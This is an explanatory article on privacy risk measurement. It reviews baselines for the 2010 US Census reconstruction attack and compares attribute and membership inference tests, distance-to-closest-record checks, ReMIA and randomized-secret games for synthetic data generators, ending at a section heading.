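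An owner who wants to know whether individual records leaked should start with a control group. Comparing the attack with a predictor trained on the original data instead shows whether the attacker does better than a very well-informed outsider. If the attack beats that predictor, that is strong evidence of leakage. If it doesn't, the owner still needs the control group's result to judge whether records leaked.

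### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The longest argument about baselines concerns the Census Bureau's 2010 tables. The Bureau had protected them by swapping some households' records with those of similar households nearby. Its researchers later attacked the tables. Each published count is an equation that the underlying records must satisfy, so a solver can search for a set of records that fits all the counts. The researchers then linked the reconstructed records to commercial files containing names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and took each person's race and ethnicity from the reconstruction.

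In 2019 John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, reported that the attack had correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population and re-identified 17%. He gave no baseline for either figure. The reconstruction rate also depends on how closely ages must match. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 46.6% if the age must match to the year and 91.9% if it need only fall in the right age band.

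Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group, and in 2021 they added a control. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) describes their method. They simulated 10,000 blocks, the smallest census areas, by drawing block sizes, ages and sexes from national figures. They then "reconstructed" each block by drawing ages and sexes again at random, and assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, the average share of residents who belong to their block's largest group. About 41% of the random records matched a resident on every field, only a few points below the Bureau's rate. Dividing 41% by 78% gives 53%, so a random age and sex matched someone in the block about half the time, presumably because large blocks contain people of most ages.

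This shows that the 46% means little on its own. An attacker with a random list that is 41% correct cannot tell which records are correct. Ruggles thinks the same is true of the Bureau's reconstruction, and writes that a private investigator would give up after realising that most of the records were wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, adds that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each assigns different identities to the records.

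Abowd and colleagues calculated how much any two reconstructions of the same block could differ. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction fits the published tables when ages are grouped into bands. Across the country, no alternative reconstruction could differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of records. An attacker can do this calculation from public data and so learn which blocks' reconstructions to trust. Where several reconstructions fit, an attacker can produce many of them and trust the records that keep recurring. This method is by Travis Dick and colleagues, and Ted describes it in *Research highlights* on a privacy consultant's blog.

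### Guessing the majority race

Francis tried a baseline that needs only a person's address. It guesses that the person belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block. This guess was 75% precise for 98% of people. The Bureau's attack reached the same precision for 85% of people, and the attacker also had to know their correct age and sex. For 11% of people, the majority guess was right virtually every time because everyone on their block belonged to the same group.

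Francis ran this on a version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had protected with the noise it planned for 2020, and got almost the same results as with the older tables. The Bureau considers such guesses legitimate. In its handbook's example, Alice guesses that Bob is White because 89.4% of Montana's residents are. Francis concluded that the Bureau had not demonstrated a meaningful threat, since its attack did no better than an inference it intended to allow. Bun and colleagues used a similar argument to defend the Bureau's noise.

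The Bureau replied that the people at risk are hidden in the average. In one Alabama block, the published tables allow only one reconstruction, with 12 Black and four White residents. One of the White residents is the block's only man aged 67 to 69. Guessing the majority race would wrongly label him Black. Three of the other 15 residents are White, so a guess drawn at random from their races would be right only 20% of the time. An attacker who knows his age, sex and address can find his reconstructed record and see that he is listed as White.

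*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) compares the Census Bureau's attack with guessing the most common race on the block, for people who were the only person of their sex and age there. Among those who did not belong to the block's largest group, the majority guess is always wrong, while the attack was 89% precise with commercial data and 82% precise with accurate ages, sexes and addresses. Abowd and Hawes also object to treating the majority guess as harmless, because they would not publish a block's most common race without protection.

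### The Bureau's leave-one-out comparison

A full leave-one-out comparison would mean repeating the swapping, tabulation and reconstruction once for each person in the census, with that person removed. Abowd and colleagues judged this impossible to compute and used two guessers instead. One picks the block's most common race and ethnicity, and the other picks at random in proportion to the block's makeup. On a block of nine White residents and one Asian resident, with each target left out in turn, the majority guesser is right about all nine White residents and wrong about the Asian resident, which gives 90%. The proportional guesser is right 8/9 of the time about each White resident and never about the Asian resident, which gives 80% (the paper reports 81.1%).

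For the real comparison they left the target in the block's figures, which makes the guessers look slightly better than they should. With accurate ages, sexes and addresses, the precision was:

| Method | Everyone | Most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Commonest value on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random, in proportion to the block | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The most exposed people are those outside their block's largest group who are unique by sex and age band and live where only one reconstruction fits. The first column supports Francis, since the attack beat the majority guess by only 1.3 points. With the less accurate commercial files, the attack did worse than the majority guess, at 41.2% against 45.9%.

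The size of the exposed group depends on the attacker's data. Francis and Wagner describe the result as 95% precision on 0.3% of the population, which appears to refer to the 908,000 members of this group who are in the commercial files. The Bureau's main figure, which assumes an attacker with accurate data, is 3.4 million people, about 1.1% of the population. That attacker found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was right for 2.3 million.

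The second column is a problem because the Bureau selected the group using people's true answers. The majority guess must fail for people selected because they differ from the majority, and an attacker doesn't know in advance who they are. A fairer measure is how often an attacker is right when the reconstruction gives a unique person a minority race, which can be roughly estimated from the figures in Abowd and Hawes. Their rates imply that, of every 1,000 people unique by sex and age, about 805 belong to the block's largest group. The attack wrongly gives a minority race to about 28 of them. Of the other 195, it gets the race right for about 137 and wrong for about 31. A minority result is therefore correct between 70% and 83% of the time, depending on how many of those 31 errors also name a minority race.

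That figure is well below 95%, but it covers all blocks, not only those with a single possible reconstruction. It is still far higher than either guesser could achieve for such people, so the leak does not come from how the Bureau chose the group. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 noise system to the 2010 data, the attack's precision on the most exposed group fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly what random guessing in proportion to the block's makeup achieves.

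Francis and Wagner still think the Bureau may overstate the risk, because its baseline guesses ignored names. An attacker who knows the address also knows the name, and could predict race from both, as Kenny and colleagues did. Abowd and colleagues reply that their attack ignored names too. They add that fields such as household relationships, which are harder to guess from a name or a neighbourhood, would widen the gap between attack and baseline. *DeSIA*, an attack on census-style tables, avoids the dispute by replacing the secret field with random values, so names and neighbours don't help anyone guess it.

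The census also shows a limit of combining precision and recall into one score for a whole population. By the formula above, the Bureau's attack, with 95% precision on 0.3% of people, scores about 0.71. The majority guess is almost always right for 11% of people and scores about 0.99, so the attack would count as worse than the baseline. But the majority guess is most reliable for residents of blocks where everyone belongs to the same group, while the attack exposes people who differ from their neighbours. Francis and Wagner allow an owner to choose a group of targets beforehand, which would solve this if the owner already suspects which group is exposed.

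## How utility distorts privacy scores for synthetic data

With synthetic data, the usual attribute attack and the usual utility check are the same calculation. Both train a classifier on the synthetic rows and apply it to real people. If the classifier is right about 70% of a hospital's patients, an analyst reports 70% as the synthetic table's utility, and a privacy auditor could report the same 70% as its risk.

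### One calculation, two names

Hittmeir, Mayer and Ekelhart (2020), in *A Baseline for Attribute Disclosure Risk in Synthetic Data*, made this link explicit. They used a 1987 survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia and ran four generators on it. Their attacker knows six facts about a woman, such as her age, education and number of children, and wants to know which type of contraception she uses, if any. The attacker trains six kinds of classifier on one table and takes a majority vote:

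| Table the attacker trained on | Correct guesses about the real women |
|---|---|
| Original records | 66.8% |
| synthpop | 55.0% |
| Bayesian network | 51.4% |
| Bayesian network with differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Synthetic Data Vault | 38.4% |
| None (always the most common answer) | 42.7% |

The Synthetic Data Vault's table scored as the safest under the attack but was the least useful to a researcher studying contraception, who would have made better predictions by always guessing the most common answer. Hittmeir and colleagues remark that these two results describe "one fact from two different perspectives". The conflict between privacy and utility is sharpest when analysts want to predict the sensitive field. Hittmeir and colleagues expect it to be milder when analysts use that field only to predict something else.

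The attack score also depends on how the auditor treats people who have no matching row in the synthetic data. A popular measure called correct attribution probability finds the synthetic rows that match everything the attacker knows and computes the share that have the right secret value. With six known facts, an average of 611 of the 1,473 women had no matching row in the synthpop table. Counting those women as safe gave a score of about 31%. Leaving them out raised it to 53%, and using the nearest rows instead gave 52%.

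Hittmeir and colleagues attacked only women whose records the generators had used, so their scores reflect both general patterns and any leakage. One comparison suggests there was little leakage. When the attacker knew six facts instead of three, look-ups in the original table went from 55% to 84% correct, because six facts often match only the woman's own row. Look-ups in the synthetic table from the Bayesian network without noise went only from 45% to 46%.

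If the known fields are correlated with the secret one, an attribute inference attack works even on a person whose record the generator never used. Houssiau and colleagues call this the base rate problem, and say researchers disagree about whether such a success violates privacy. Their toolbox avoids the question by giving the target a random value in the secret field, so that general patterns can't help the attacker.

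An owner who keeps the real values can instead compare the attack's accuracy on members with its accuracy on a control group. The control group accuracy is the utility score if the analyst tests utility on people the generator never used, so an owner who has run that test already has the control result.

### Three generators

Suppose the hospital is choosing between three generators. It trains each on the same 1,000 patients, holds back another 1,000, and uses each synthetic table to guess whether the patients in both groups smoke. Half of them do, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

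| Generator | Correct on members | Correct on non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| B | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| C | 58% | 50% | 8 points |

By raw accuracy on members, B is the worst generator, A is close behind, and C is the safest. By the gap, C is the worst and A is the safest. A's raw score is high because its data is useful. Its table shows how smoking relates to age and diagnosis, which helps an attacker guess about anyone, and its members are no more exposed than people outside the training data. C's raw score is low because its data is useless, even though its members lose the most from being in the training data.

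Useless data can still leak. C, for example, could get these results by copying 160 of the 1,000 training records into its table and filling the other rows with random values. The attacker would be right about all 160 copied patients and half of the remaining 840, or 580 in total. B could get its results by copying 250 records and modelling the general pattern well. The attacker would then be right about all 250 copied patients and 80% of the other 750, or 850 in total.

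On these assumptions, B copied more people than C, yet its gap is smaller. An attacker using the general pattern would have guessed correctly for 200 of B's 250 copied patients anyway, so copying added 50 correct guesses, compared with 80 for C. Anonymeter's formula divides the gap by the share of guesses the general pattern gets wrong. This gives B 0.25 and C 0.16, which are the shares of members copied. Whether B or C ranks worse therefore depends on whether the owner counts copied records or extra correct guesses. A scores zero on both measures.

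Detecting gaps this small requires large test groups. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error of the gap is about two points. With 100, it is more than five points, so the hospital could not tell B from A.

The experts Pilgram and colleagues consulted agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for members and can be meaningfully measured by comparison with non-members. They also agreed that a high relative score should count as unacceptable only if the absolute score is high too. C might pass under that rule, since an attacker who is right 58% of the time can't be sure of much. But if the attacker can tell the 160 copied rows from the random ones, perhaps because the fields in the copied rows fit together sensibly, those 160 patients are fully exposed, and the average doesn't show it.

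### What publishing synthetic data gains

In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) measured how much safer a person is if the owner publishes synthetic data instead of the real table. They call this the privacy gain. For a target $t$, a real table $R$ and a synthetic table $S$, it is the attacker's advantage with the real table minus the advantage with the synthetic one:

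$$PG = \text{Adv}(R, t) - \text{Adv}(S, t).$$

In the membership version, an attacker with the real table can look for the target and always be right, so the first term is 1. A gain of 1 means the synthetic table doesn't help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means it helps as much as the real table would.

They ran the membership game with shadow models on tables of 1,000 Texas hospital stays and 1,000 census records, and attacked ten people in each dataset. Five were chosen at random, and all of them had gains close to 1. The other five were outliers, such as patients with very high charges or an unusually severe illness. Under one of the attacks, four of the five Texas outliers had average gains below 0.8 with all three generators. At a gain of 0.8, the attacker is right 60% of the time when members and non-members are equally likely. One outlier had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, so the attacker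 was almost never wrong.

The protection was also hard to predict. Under the same attack, three of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN and were better protected by a generator that samples every column independently. Even with that generator, one census outlier had a gain below 0.32 when the attacker looked at correlations between columns.

Two differentially private generators also fell short of their privacy guarantees at first. At ε = 0.1, theory guarantees a privacy gain of at least 0.89, but two Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The software read the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories directly from the private data, so one extreme bill could widen the range in the synthetic table. Taking the ranges from other data largely fixed the leak but made some statistics very inaccurate. The true average accommodation charge was between about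 9,000 and 11,000 dollars, but the average in synthetic tables from an ordinary Bayesian network with outside ranges was above 218,000 dollars.

Stadler and colleagues also calculated the gain for attribute inference from the attribute advantage with each table. For length of stay, synthetic data almost completely protected all five outliers. For race, the gain was low for some patients even at ε = 0.1, which looks like a serious failure of differential privacy.

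For one of these patients, the attacker's advantage was already small with the real table. The attacker could guess the patient's race about as well when the patient was absent from the data, so publishing a synthetic table instead could lower the advantage only slightly. A low privacy gain can therefore mean either that the synthetic table leaks as much as the real one or that the real one revealed little that was specific to this person. The data owner has to look at the advantage itself to tell which.

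In their last experiment, utility and leakage were harder to separate. They measured how much adding one outlier to the training data changed predictions for similar patients in a later year. With 1,000 real records, one outlier lowered accuracy by 0.3 or more for four of the five test patients. With synthetic data from the Bayesian network, the same outlier changed accuracy by at most 0.15. Other outliers improved predictions for similar patients, and synthetic data mostly removed that benefit as well. For rare patients, what an analyst learns from one record can also expose the person it describes, so the gap between members and non-members can't always be reduced without losing useful information.

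### Distance to closest record

Shadow modelling is expensive, and many companies and researchers use a cheaper check based on distances. The distance to closest record is how far a synthetic row lies from the most similar training record:

$$\text{DCR}(s) = \min_{x \,\in\, \text{training data}} \text{dist}(s, x).$$

For categorical data, the distance can be the share of fields that differ. A synthetic 64-year-old smoker from postcode 4021 with chronic bronchitis differs from the real lung cancer patient in one field of four, a distance of 0.25. Auditors often also report the number of synthetic rows that exactly match a training record, and the ratio between a synthetic row's distances to its closest and second-closest training records.

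A short distance between a synthetic row and a real record can mean that the generator copied the record, or that it modelled the population well enough to produce rows that resemble real people. If thousands of patients are 37-year-old non-smokers with asthma in postcode 4021, a good generator will produce exact matches for each of them without memorising anyone. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes this point and adds that having no exact matches doesn't establish privacy either. Houssiau and colleagues rightly treat a match as a problem only if the record is more likely to appear in the synthetic table when it was in the training data.

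The standard remedy is to compare the synthetic rows with real records that the owner held back from training. The owner measures how close each set lies to the training records, and the table passes if the synthetic rows are at least as far away as the held-back records. Auditors typically compare the 5th percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% of rows fall. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a ratio instead. If 5% of the held-back records lie within a distance of 0.1 of the training records, and 15% of the synthetic rows do, the score is 3.

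This comparison accounts for the closeness that real people would show, but it favours bad generators. A perfect generator's rows would be like new patients drawn from the population, so their distances would follow the same distribution as those of the held-back records. Unless the owner allows for chance, that generator will fail about half the time. A generator that produces implausible rows will pass easily because those rows are far from everyone's. Poor rows can also hide copies. If 4% of a table of 10,000 rows are exact copies and the rest are random, the 5th percentile of the distances falls among the random rows, and the table passes even though it contains 400 patients' records. Counting exact matches would catch this, but not if the generator had changed one field in each copy.

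### What the distance tests miss

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, checked these tests against membership attacks. They applied all three distance measures to more than 10,000 synthetic tables, produced by three generators from three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every table passed. The highest failure rate was 12%, for a Bayesian network trained on UK census records. Yet attacks on 100 unusual records per combination reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the records in most combinations, and above 0.8 for some. Where some tables failed, the attacks worked equally well on those that passed.

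Choosing unusual targets could exaggerate the problem, and the experts in the study by Pilgram and colleagues advise against measuring risk only on records selected as vulnerable. Yao and colleagues therefore attacked all 1,000 training records for one combination. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every table had passed. Using the average distance as a continuous score worked no better, since records with AUCs from about 0.5 to 1 had similar average distances.

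They found the same with two diffusion models, whose 20 tables all passed. A white-box attack still identified more than 20% of members with no false positives for all ten tables from TabDDPM and more than half of those from the other model. Each test included only 200 non-members, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Their most exposed record belonged to the only person in a census dataset of 48,842 people whose country of birth was "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN produced that country in 92% of its synthetic tables when it trained on this record, and in none when it did not. An attacker could search a table for that one word and be almost certain whether the person's record was in the training data. The distance test still passed all of these tables, because it compares whole rows and counts every field equally. Country is only one of 15 fields, and the rows containing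 that word differed from the person's record in other fields, so they were not the rows most similar to it.

Developers nevertheless rely on these measures. The developers of Avatar used two of them to assess its privacy, but Lautraite and colleagues point out that attacks can still succeed often when such measures suggest that a table is safe. The scores themselves can also leak private information. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that leading vendors show customers exact scores, computed on the private training data, for every table they generate. If a customer generates a table with a single row and the tool reports one exact match, the customer knows that the row is a real training record.

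Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, report that open-source metrics with default settings very often rated a generator "safe", while their own attacks succeeded on every combination of dataset and generator they tried. They write that a low risk score could mean that the generator is safe or that the measurement is poor. As an alternative, they propose creating canaries, in this case fake records, and adding a random half of them to the training data. The auditor then generates one synthetic table and measures how well an attacker can tell which canaries were included. Because inclusion is random, like the coin flip in the membership game, a good model of the population doesn't help the attacker. One run tests many canaries, though they later added that some attacks can't be captured in a single run.

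### Which table did the record come from?

ReMIA, the less compute-intensive check by Scassola and colleagues, is also designed to remove the effect of utility. In its basic form, the owner splits the real data randomly into two halves and trains the generator separately on each to produce two synthetic tables. The owner then trains a classifier to tell rows of one table from rows of the other, continuing well past overfitting until it separates them almost perfectly. Finally, the owner applies the classifier to the real records and measures how often it assigns them to the half they came from.

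The two halves come from the same population, so both synthetic tables should show the same link between smoking and cancer. A classifier therefore can't use that link to separate them, only accidental differences. Some of these are random variation in the synthetic rows, which gives no information about the real records. Others exist because a particular patient was in one half, and only these raise the score above 0.5. In the best case for the attacker, a generator that copied a quarter of its training records, as B might have, would score 0.625, and one that copied none would score 0.5.

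Scassola and colleagues tested this with tables in which they had planted a known share of real training records, and the scores closely followed the theoretical maximum. They then compared ReMIA with a distance check that works slightly differently from the one above. For each training record, it finds whether the nearest synthetic row is closer than the nearest held-back real record, and a result clearly above 50% counts as leakage. On the census dataset Adult, the results were:

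| Generator | Training records closer to a synthetic row | ReMIA (AUC) | Shadow attack on the most unusual record (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 76.4% | 0.794 | 0.828 |
| SynthPop | 56.6% | 0.674 | 0.790 |
| Aindo | 47.8% | 0.601 | 0.633 |
| Bayesian network with differential privacy, ε = 1,000 | 34.0% | 0.607 | 0.803 |
| CTGAN | 12.5% | 0.533 | 0.592 |
| Bayesian network with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.7% | 0.510 | 0.511 |

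The fourth row is an example of poor fit hiding leakage. Only a third of training records were closer to a synthetic row than to another real person's record, so the table looks very safe by distance, but the shadow attack on an unusual person reached 0.803. Of all 33 combinations of dataset and generator, the distance check scored above chance in every repetition for three, compared with 24 for ReMIA and 22 for DOMIAS.

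ReMIA requires two training runs and at most twice as much real data as one training set. It averages over records, so a hospital could get a reassuring result and still expose an individual patient, such as a 92-year-old.

Scassola and both co-authors work at Aindo, whose commercial generator is one of the eleven they tested. The results don't obviously favour it, since both attacks detected leakage and it ranked below several rivals on ReMIA. Their finding that some synthetic data balances privacy and quality better than older anonymisation should be treated with more caution. Stadler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but the two groups compared synthetic data with different anonymisation methods. Stadler and colleagues followed a procedure from England's health service that removes rows with rare values and groups the rest into coarser categories. Scassola and colleagues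 added random noise to each field with a tool that Aindo also makes.

### How researchers justify privacy claims

*Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) examines how often machine learning papers offer any such evidence. It is based on a full-text search of about 18,200 papers accepted at ICML, NeurIPS and ACL in 2024 and 2025. The search covered phrases that indicate synthetic data, privacy language such as "privacy-preserving" or "GDPR", and evidence such as differential privacy or a membership inference test. Many papers that used synthetic data mentioned privacy without any such evidence. Of the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data and mentioned privacy, only a small minority backed up their privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack.

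Keyword searches measure this crudely. The privacy list includes any word that starts with "anonym", so a paper that thanks its anonymous reviewers would count as making a privacy claim. The evidence list includes "epsilon" and "delta", which appear in many papers unrelated to privacy. These errors bias the result in opposite directions, and the exact shares deserve little weight. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung attribute the near-universal privacy language at NeurIPS to its compulsory ethics statements. A paper may also use synthetic data only to get more training examples, and then it doesn't need privacy evidence.

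They also compared the public claims of seven commercial tools. Some vendors offer differential privacy or run their own attacks. Others rely on weaker evidence, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security certificates, which cover how a company handles data and don't test whether its synthetic rows leak.

They propose a minimum standard for anyone who presents synthetic data as private. Authors would state which attacker they have in mind and which risks they did not address, and give at least one piece of evidence, such as a guarantee with its ε or the result of an attack. This would improve on current practice, but as written it doesn't require a comparison with non-members. The maker of generator C could meet the standard by reporting that an attribute attack was right only 58% of the time, while the maker of generator A would have to report 80% for the same attack.

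## Attribute inference that isolates one record's contribution

The hospital could tell generators A, B and C apart only because it had held back a control group. Annamalai and colleagues remove the need for one by replacing the target's secret with the result of a coin flip before the generator trains. Smoking, age and diagnosis can't predict that result, so an attacker who knows everything about the population would guess it correctly half the time from that knowledge alone.

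### The game

Suppose smoking status is the secret field in the hospital's table, and the attacker knows all the others. The game runs like this:

1. The challenger draws a table of 1,000 patients.
2. The challenger picks a random target from the patients whose known fields match nobody else's.
3. The challenger flips a coin and writes "smoker" or "non-smoker" in the target's row accordingly, whatever the truth. The other 999 rows keep their real values.
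4. The challenger trains a generator on this table and samples a synthetic table from it.
5. The attacker receives the synthetic table and the known fields of all 1,000 patients, and learns which patient is the target.
6. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

If a fair coin sets the target's smoking status in the training data, an attacker who answers "smoker" because 90% of similar patients smoke will be right half the time. The coin can affect the synthetic table only through the target's row, so any accuracy above 50% is leakage from that row. This solves the base rate problem that Houssiau and colleagues described. Francis and Wagner point out that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's well-known 2003 attack likewise needed no special baseline, because its secrets were zeros and ones in equal numbers.

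The drawback is computing time, because each coin flip changes the training data and the challenger has to retrain the generator for every target. A comparison with a control group needs only one training run.

### Solving for everyone's secret at once

Annamalai and colleagues also designed a new attack that infers all 1,000 secrets together and then picks out the target's. For example, suppose a table contains three people. Anna is married and employed, Ben is married but has no job, and Carla is employed but unmarried. The attacker knows this and wants to know who smokes.

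In the synthetic table, 55% of married people smoke, as do 95% of employed people and 70% of people overall. Two of the three real people are married, so the attacker estimates that 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 of them smoke. The same calculation gives 1.9 smokers among the employed and 2.1 in total. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if Anna, Ben and Carla smoke and 0 if they don't:

$$a + b = 1.1, \qquad a + c = 1.9, \qquad a + b + c = 2.1.$$

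Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $c = 1.0$, and subtracting the second from the third gives $b = 0.2$. That leaves $a = 0.9$. These round to 1, 0 and 1, so Anna and Carla smoke. The true counts were 1, 2 and 2, so all three estimates were slightly wrong, but the errors were too small to change the rounded values.

With more counts, the equations usually contradict each other. Suppose 70% of synthetic people who are both married and employed smoke, which adds the equation $a = 0.7$. No values satisfy all four equations, so the attacker uses a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the values that miss by the least in total:

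$$\text{minimise } \sum_j \Big|\, r_j - \sum_{i \in G_j} t_i \Big| \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le t_i \le 1.$$

Here $r_j$ is the estimated number of smokers in group $G_j$, and $t_i$ is the unknown for person $i$. In the example the smallest possible total miss is 0.2, and every solution that achieves it still rounds to 1, 0 and 1.

In the experiments, people in each group shared the same values in two known fields, such as "married and employed". A table of 1,000 people gave about 5,000 of these counts on average, several times the number of secrets. Using one known field gave only about 100 counts, and the attack failed. Using three gave over 100,000, but the groups were smaller and the counts less reliable, so the attack did slightly worse than with two.

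The attacker multiplies a group's smoking rate in the synthetic data by the group's real size, instead of counting synthetic smokers. If the generator makes too many married people, for example, the smoking rate among them may still be right. This step raised accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points. The attacker needs no knowledge of the generator and no reference models, and the largest version of the attack took about 19 minutes.

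### Accuracy and the size of the synthetic table

Annamalai and colleagues used 1,000 records at a time from two public datasets and played 500 games for each setting. One came from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and had 16 fields for people in California, with sex as the secret attribute. The other recorded the San Francisco fire department's responses to calls in ten fields, and the secret attribute was whether the responding unit could provide advanced life support.

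They attacked three main generators: a Bayesian network, CTGAN, and RAP, which adjusts a synthetic table until its cross-tabulations match the real ones. They measured utility by the average relative error in cross-tabulations of three fields, leaving out counts of ten or fewer. An error of 0.15 means that a count of 100 is typically off by about 15. The results for RAP were:

| Synthetic rows | Attack accuracy, census survey | Error, census survey | Attack accuracy, fire calls | Error, fire calls |
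|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 0.47 | 54.8% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 0.15 | 73.0% | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 0.01 | 94.8% | 0.01 |

The paper reports inconsistent results for the middle row. Elsewhere it gives 65.4% and 68.6% at 1,000 rows for the best of three attacks, including this one. With 500 games, a score near 70% also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

RAP is an unusually easy target because its developers designed it to preserve the statistics the attacker uses. But the attack also reached an AUC above 0.75 against the Bayesian network on both datasets. Against CTGAN, it stayed near 50% at every size. CTGAN's error never fell below about 0.66, so the equations the attacker took from its tables described the real people badly.

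That result doesn't show that CTGAN is safe, because a case like the rare country of birth that Yao and colleagues found would barely change an average over randomly chosen targets.

Annamalai and colleagues also tested two older attacks in the game. One copies the secret from the nearest synthetic row, and the other trains a classifier on the synthetic table. With a million rows from RAP, the new attack beat them by 9.6 points on the census survey and 4.8 on the fire calls, margins small enough that the older attacks also did much better than chance. With 1,000 or 10,000 rows, the older attacks did better than the new one.

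### Why more rows reveal more

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 real patients are married and employed, the target is one of them, and the generator has stored this group's smoking rate exactly. Changing the target's smoking status moves that rate by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points.

In a synthetic table of 1,000 rows, about 40 will belong to this group. The smoking rate among 40 randomly drawn rows varies by about eight points from one table to the next, which hides the target's effect of 2.5 points. In a table of a million rows, about 40,000 will belong to the group, and the rate varies by only a quarter of a point, a tenth of the target's effect.

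The trained generator is the same whether the synthetic table is small or large, so a test on a small table can make it look much safer than it is. Annamalai and colleagues recommend testing with more rows than the owner plans to release. This matters most when a vendor lets customers draw as many rows as they like, because limiting the size of each file then gives no protection.

The attack is an instance of the fundamental law of information recovery, the informal principle that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. The number of questions matters because even exact answers to 100 questions are consistent with many possible sets of 1,000 secrets. Against RAP on the fire data, going from 1,000 counts to 10,000 raised the attack's accuracy by more than 20 points. The accuracy of the answers matters too. Dinur and Nissim showed that in a table of $n$ people, an attacker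 can recover nearly all the secrets if the errors in enough counts over random groups stay well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 for 1,000 people.

### The measured trade-off

To compare generators, Annamalai and colleagues required that the best of the three attacks be right less than 60% of the time and that the error be below 0.20. They also applied the 0.20 limit to a different error measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between real and synthetic shares. None of the three generators met both limits at any size, on either dataset.

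| | Census survey | Fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest attack accuracy with error below 0.20 | 60.8% (Bayesian network, 1,000 rows) | 68.6% (RAP, 1,000 rows) |
| Lowest error with attack accuracy below 60% | 0.47 (RAP, 100 rows) | 0.54 (RAP, 100 rows) |

The result on the fire data is clear. On the census survey, the Bayesian network missed the limit by 0.8 points, less than the standard error, so it could have passed with a slightly different limit or another 500 games. Annamalai and colleagues say there is no agreed accuracy at which an attack becomes a serious breach.

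The experiments all used training sets of only 1,000 records. In a group of 4,000 married and employed people, one person's smoking status would change the smoking rate by 0.025 percentage points instead of 2.5, and the attacker would need far more synthetic rows to detect the difference. The results therefore apply more to a clinic's table than to a national one.

### Differentially private generators

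RAP has a differentially private version, which adds noise to the statistics before fitting the synthetic table. With a million synthetic rows from the census survey and ε = 10, the new attack's accuracy fell by 38.4 points, to about 49%, which is chance. The accuracy of the older attacks fell by 31.0 and 28.2 points. The cost in utility was large:

| Version of RAP | Error, census survey | Error, fire calls |
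|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ε = 100 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| ε = 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| ε = 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

At ε = 10, a count of 100 in the census survey is typically off by 37, an error of 0.37, which is well above the limit of 0.20. The total variation distance rose from 0.01 to 0.22. The best compromise in the study was ε = 100 on the census survey, where the error was 0.15 and the private version balanced accuracy and protection better than any generator without noise. The private version had no such advantage on the fire data.

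The formal guarantee explains little of this protection, since it rules out almost nothing at ε = 10 and above. The noise stopped these three attacks, but a better one might succeed.

With the private version of RAP, the attack's accuracy no longer depended on the number of synthetic rows. RAP adds its noise before it generates any rows, so a larger table lets the attacker estimate the noisy statistics more precisely, but not the real ones. Noise did not help the Bayesian network in this way. The private Bayesian network had a higher error than private RAP at every ε and was no better a compromise than the ordinary Bayesian network. At ε = 100, the classifier attack on it was still 23.2 points more accurate with a million rows than with 100.

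### When accuracy really does cost privacy

In an ordinary attribute attack, generator A looked almost as dangerous as B because its table showed how smoking relates to age and diagnosis. The coin flip removes that effect. Using the earlier assumptions, where B copied 250 of its 1,000 training records and C copied 160, the scores would be:

| Generator | Raw accuracy on members | Accuracy with a random secret |
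|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 85% | 62.5% |
| C | 58% | 58% |

The attacker is right about every copied target and about half of the others, so the score depends only on how many records the generator copied, and A is no longer penalized for producing a useful table.

RAP's score still rises with its accuracy, this time because a count that is exactly right for 1,000 people depends on each person's answers. But much of that accuracy does little to help an analyst learn about the population.

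One baseline in the study drew 1,000 rows at random, with repeats, from the 1,000 real ones, and had an error of 0.15 on the census survey. By the usual statistical argument, a random sample of 1,000 Californians would differ from the whole state by roughly the same amount. An analyst who uses 1,000 synthetic rows to study California therefore has an error of about 0.21, since the two errors partly cancel when they combine. With a million synthetic rows, the error is still about 0.15, because the original sample was off by that much.

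The analyst gains modestly from the extra rows, while the attacker gains at least 15 points of accuracy. The comparison is different for a hospital manager who needs exact figures about the hospital's own patients. Annamalai and colleagues measured error against the 1,000 real records, which suits the manager's needs better than the analyst's. The analyst still faces a trade-off even at 1,000 rows, because the attack against RAP was already right well over 60% of the time at that size.

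### Does a random secret make the target unusual?

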